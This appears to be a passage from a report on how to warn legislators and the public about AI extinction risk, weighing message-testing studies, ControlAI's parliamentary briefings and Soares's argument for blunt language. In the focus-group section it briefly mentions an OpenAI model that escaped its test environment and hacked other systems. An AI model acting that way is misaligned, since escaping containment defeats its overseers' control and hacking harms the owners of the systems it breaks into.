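In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in APS News, the American Physical Society's newspaper, quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider had never said it, and Simon told the editor so after the issue had gone to print. A later letter in APS News argued that Schneider's genuine remark of 1989 was hardly better, since he did say "we have to offer up scary scenarios". The letter has a point, because that wording could be read either as describing the pressure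 on scientists or as approving of giving in to it. Schneider replied to Simon that he had been complaining about the pressure, and that his critics always left out his two remedies for it.

One remedy was to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. A one-page briefing backed by a full assessment does the same. The other remedy was to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, which has proved difficult for AI. The 2023 statement that set AI beside pandemics and nuclear war conveys urgency, but CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that the comparison with nuclear war encourages all-or-nothing thinking. It suggests comparing AI with nuclear winter instead, because the effects of nuclear winter spread through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS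 statement on AI* says that comparing AI with other threats might provoke a backlash, but that the data do not clearly show one.

One advantage of the Doomsday Clock is that its hands can move back as well as forward. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used the clock since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. The hands stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953 and at seventeen in 1991, and people accept that the setting will change. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, attribute the clock's fame partly to its "simplicity and bluntness", but it gives no probability, so an official can't use it to choose a policy.

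Warnings that name a single threshold or date are hard to revise. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner describes how people came to see 1.5 °C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. Sagan's warhead threshold caused similar trouble in the 1980s, and predicting a single year for the arrival of superintelligence could too.

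### Tests of AI messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that warnings about extinction fail to persuade people to act. In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

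The suggested explanations are that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These are plausible, but the test did not compare them.

A low score in the ranking doesn't mean that a message fails, because someone who finds all four messages compelling still has to put one of them last. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, which suggests that the results depend on wording as well as subject. In the team's focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with political action. The team also wrote that warnings of extinction had produced no public mobilisation. That was fair in 2025, but ten months later Coxon's resignation post prompted a rush of proposals in Congress.

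More importantly, the study compared warnings about different topics and didn't test the same warning with and without its caveats, so the results can't show that people ignore careful warnings. The results do favour concrete warnings, which helps an honest speaker because the concrete claims about AI are mostly the ones that someone has measured.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the company ran in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions to messages about AI risk. The sequence that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. This gives some support to a briefing that follows a similar order,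 from measurement to judgement. But job losses are not evidence that people will lose control of AI, and a speaker who presents the two together may imply that they are.

Other tests suggest that frightening material can persuade the public. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how much something they have just read changed their views.

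In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk by Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him on stage. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50 to 70 per cent. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded.

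| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 per cent | None |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 per cent | 10 per cent |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | None | 20 per cent |

These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and only two experts changed their answers. Still, the pattern should worry anyone who briefs lawmakers, most of whom are newcomers to the subject. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour of argument. Newcomers may be swayed just as easily by the next speaker. Experts seem harder to sway. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), short readings on AI safety did not clearly change AI experts' views.

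### What happens in meetings with legislators

Those tests all used voters, audiences or experts, but *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on legislators. In late 2021, the researchers and an AI think tank sent one of six emails, chosen at random, to each of about 7,300 American state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

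Emails that told stories raised legislators' engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control email, and emails with expert information did just as well. Clicks are weak evidence of how legislators will vote, though, and none of the emails concerned extinction.

Reaching a few well-informed legislators may matter more than reaching them all. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research showing that when legislators join a new committee mid-term, their usual allies start to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. Both sound and exaggerated briefings can spread through a legislature this way.

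The fullest account of AI briefings is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. She reports that 80 to 85 per cent of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Staff had warned her group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but one in three of those she met did. She found that showing them the list of scientists and company heads who had signed the 2023 statement worked better than asserting the danger herself.

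According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the statement had 125 signatories from Westminster and the devolved legislatures by May 2026. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support it signed after a meeting. The post reports no new law, and it discloses that its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI. One campaign it uses for comparison, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, collected 412 MPs' signatures on climate change and ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008.

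ControlAI's results show that legislators will sign a warning about extinction. They are weaker evidence that overstating the risk works. The statement includes no probability or date, and its sentence about extinction accurately reports what scientists and executives have said. Politicians who wanted regulation could sign it whatever they thought the odds of extinction were.

García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recommends much of what a sound briefing needs. She values competence over confidence, because legislators meet confident people all day and have learned to distrust them. She advises speakers to say how certain they are of each claim, admit when a question is outside their expertise and give every party the same message. After one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", she began raising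 practical next steps earlier. She doesn't always follow her own advice about certainty. In the same article, she states an inference as fact when she writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably".

A practical next step can be modest. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of American voters, found that they preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one, so a legislator who asks for mandatory testing does not need to frighten the public into supporting it.

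### The case for blunt language

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons not to lead with milder harms. People notice when a speaker hides their real worry. Hiding it is probably unnecessary, since he has found elected officials receptive. At one dinner, an official was more worried about superintelligence than the guests would admit to being. Measures against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism will not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Finally, there may be too little time to introduce people to the subject gradually.

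In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares discusses SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. They were not, and the governor vetoed the bill. One of the drafters concluded that even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too mild to make sense. He argues that someone who expects everyone to die doesn't ask for an annual report, and that legislators could sense that something was "fishy". He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

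His other evidence is also hard to interpret. Of seven national security professionals asked to endorse his book, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment publicly, and he can't share the details of his private dinners.

Soares is right that a speaker who thinks extinction is likely would mislead a lawmaker by leaving it out. The omission would also hide the reason for the request. If a group whose real aim is to halt superintelligence mentions only fraud and job losses in its briefing, it fails the test of disclosure as badly as if it had hidden a sponsor. Soares's criticism of small requests also has merit. A speaker whose own estimate of the risk is far above the threshold for an expensive policy needs to explain why they are asking only for reports, for example because the reports will show whether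 to go further.

His argument from urgency is weaker. A short deadline is a reason to speak now and ask for a decision soon, but it isn't evidence that the danger is certain. It also leaves less time to recover from a mistake. If a senator repeats a 20 per cent figure in October and an opponent shows in November that the figure referred to something else, the person who briefed the senator may not get another meeting before the vote.

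Soares says that by "courage" he means the content of a warning, not its tone, and he accepts that overconfidence can put people off. On that reading, he could tell a senator that he expects superintelligence to kill everyone and that he wants a halt, as long as he also said that this is his own judgement, that many researchers give much lower odds, and what evidence would change his mind.
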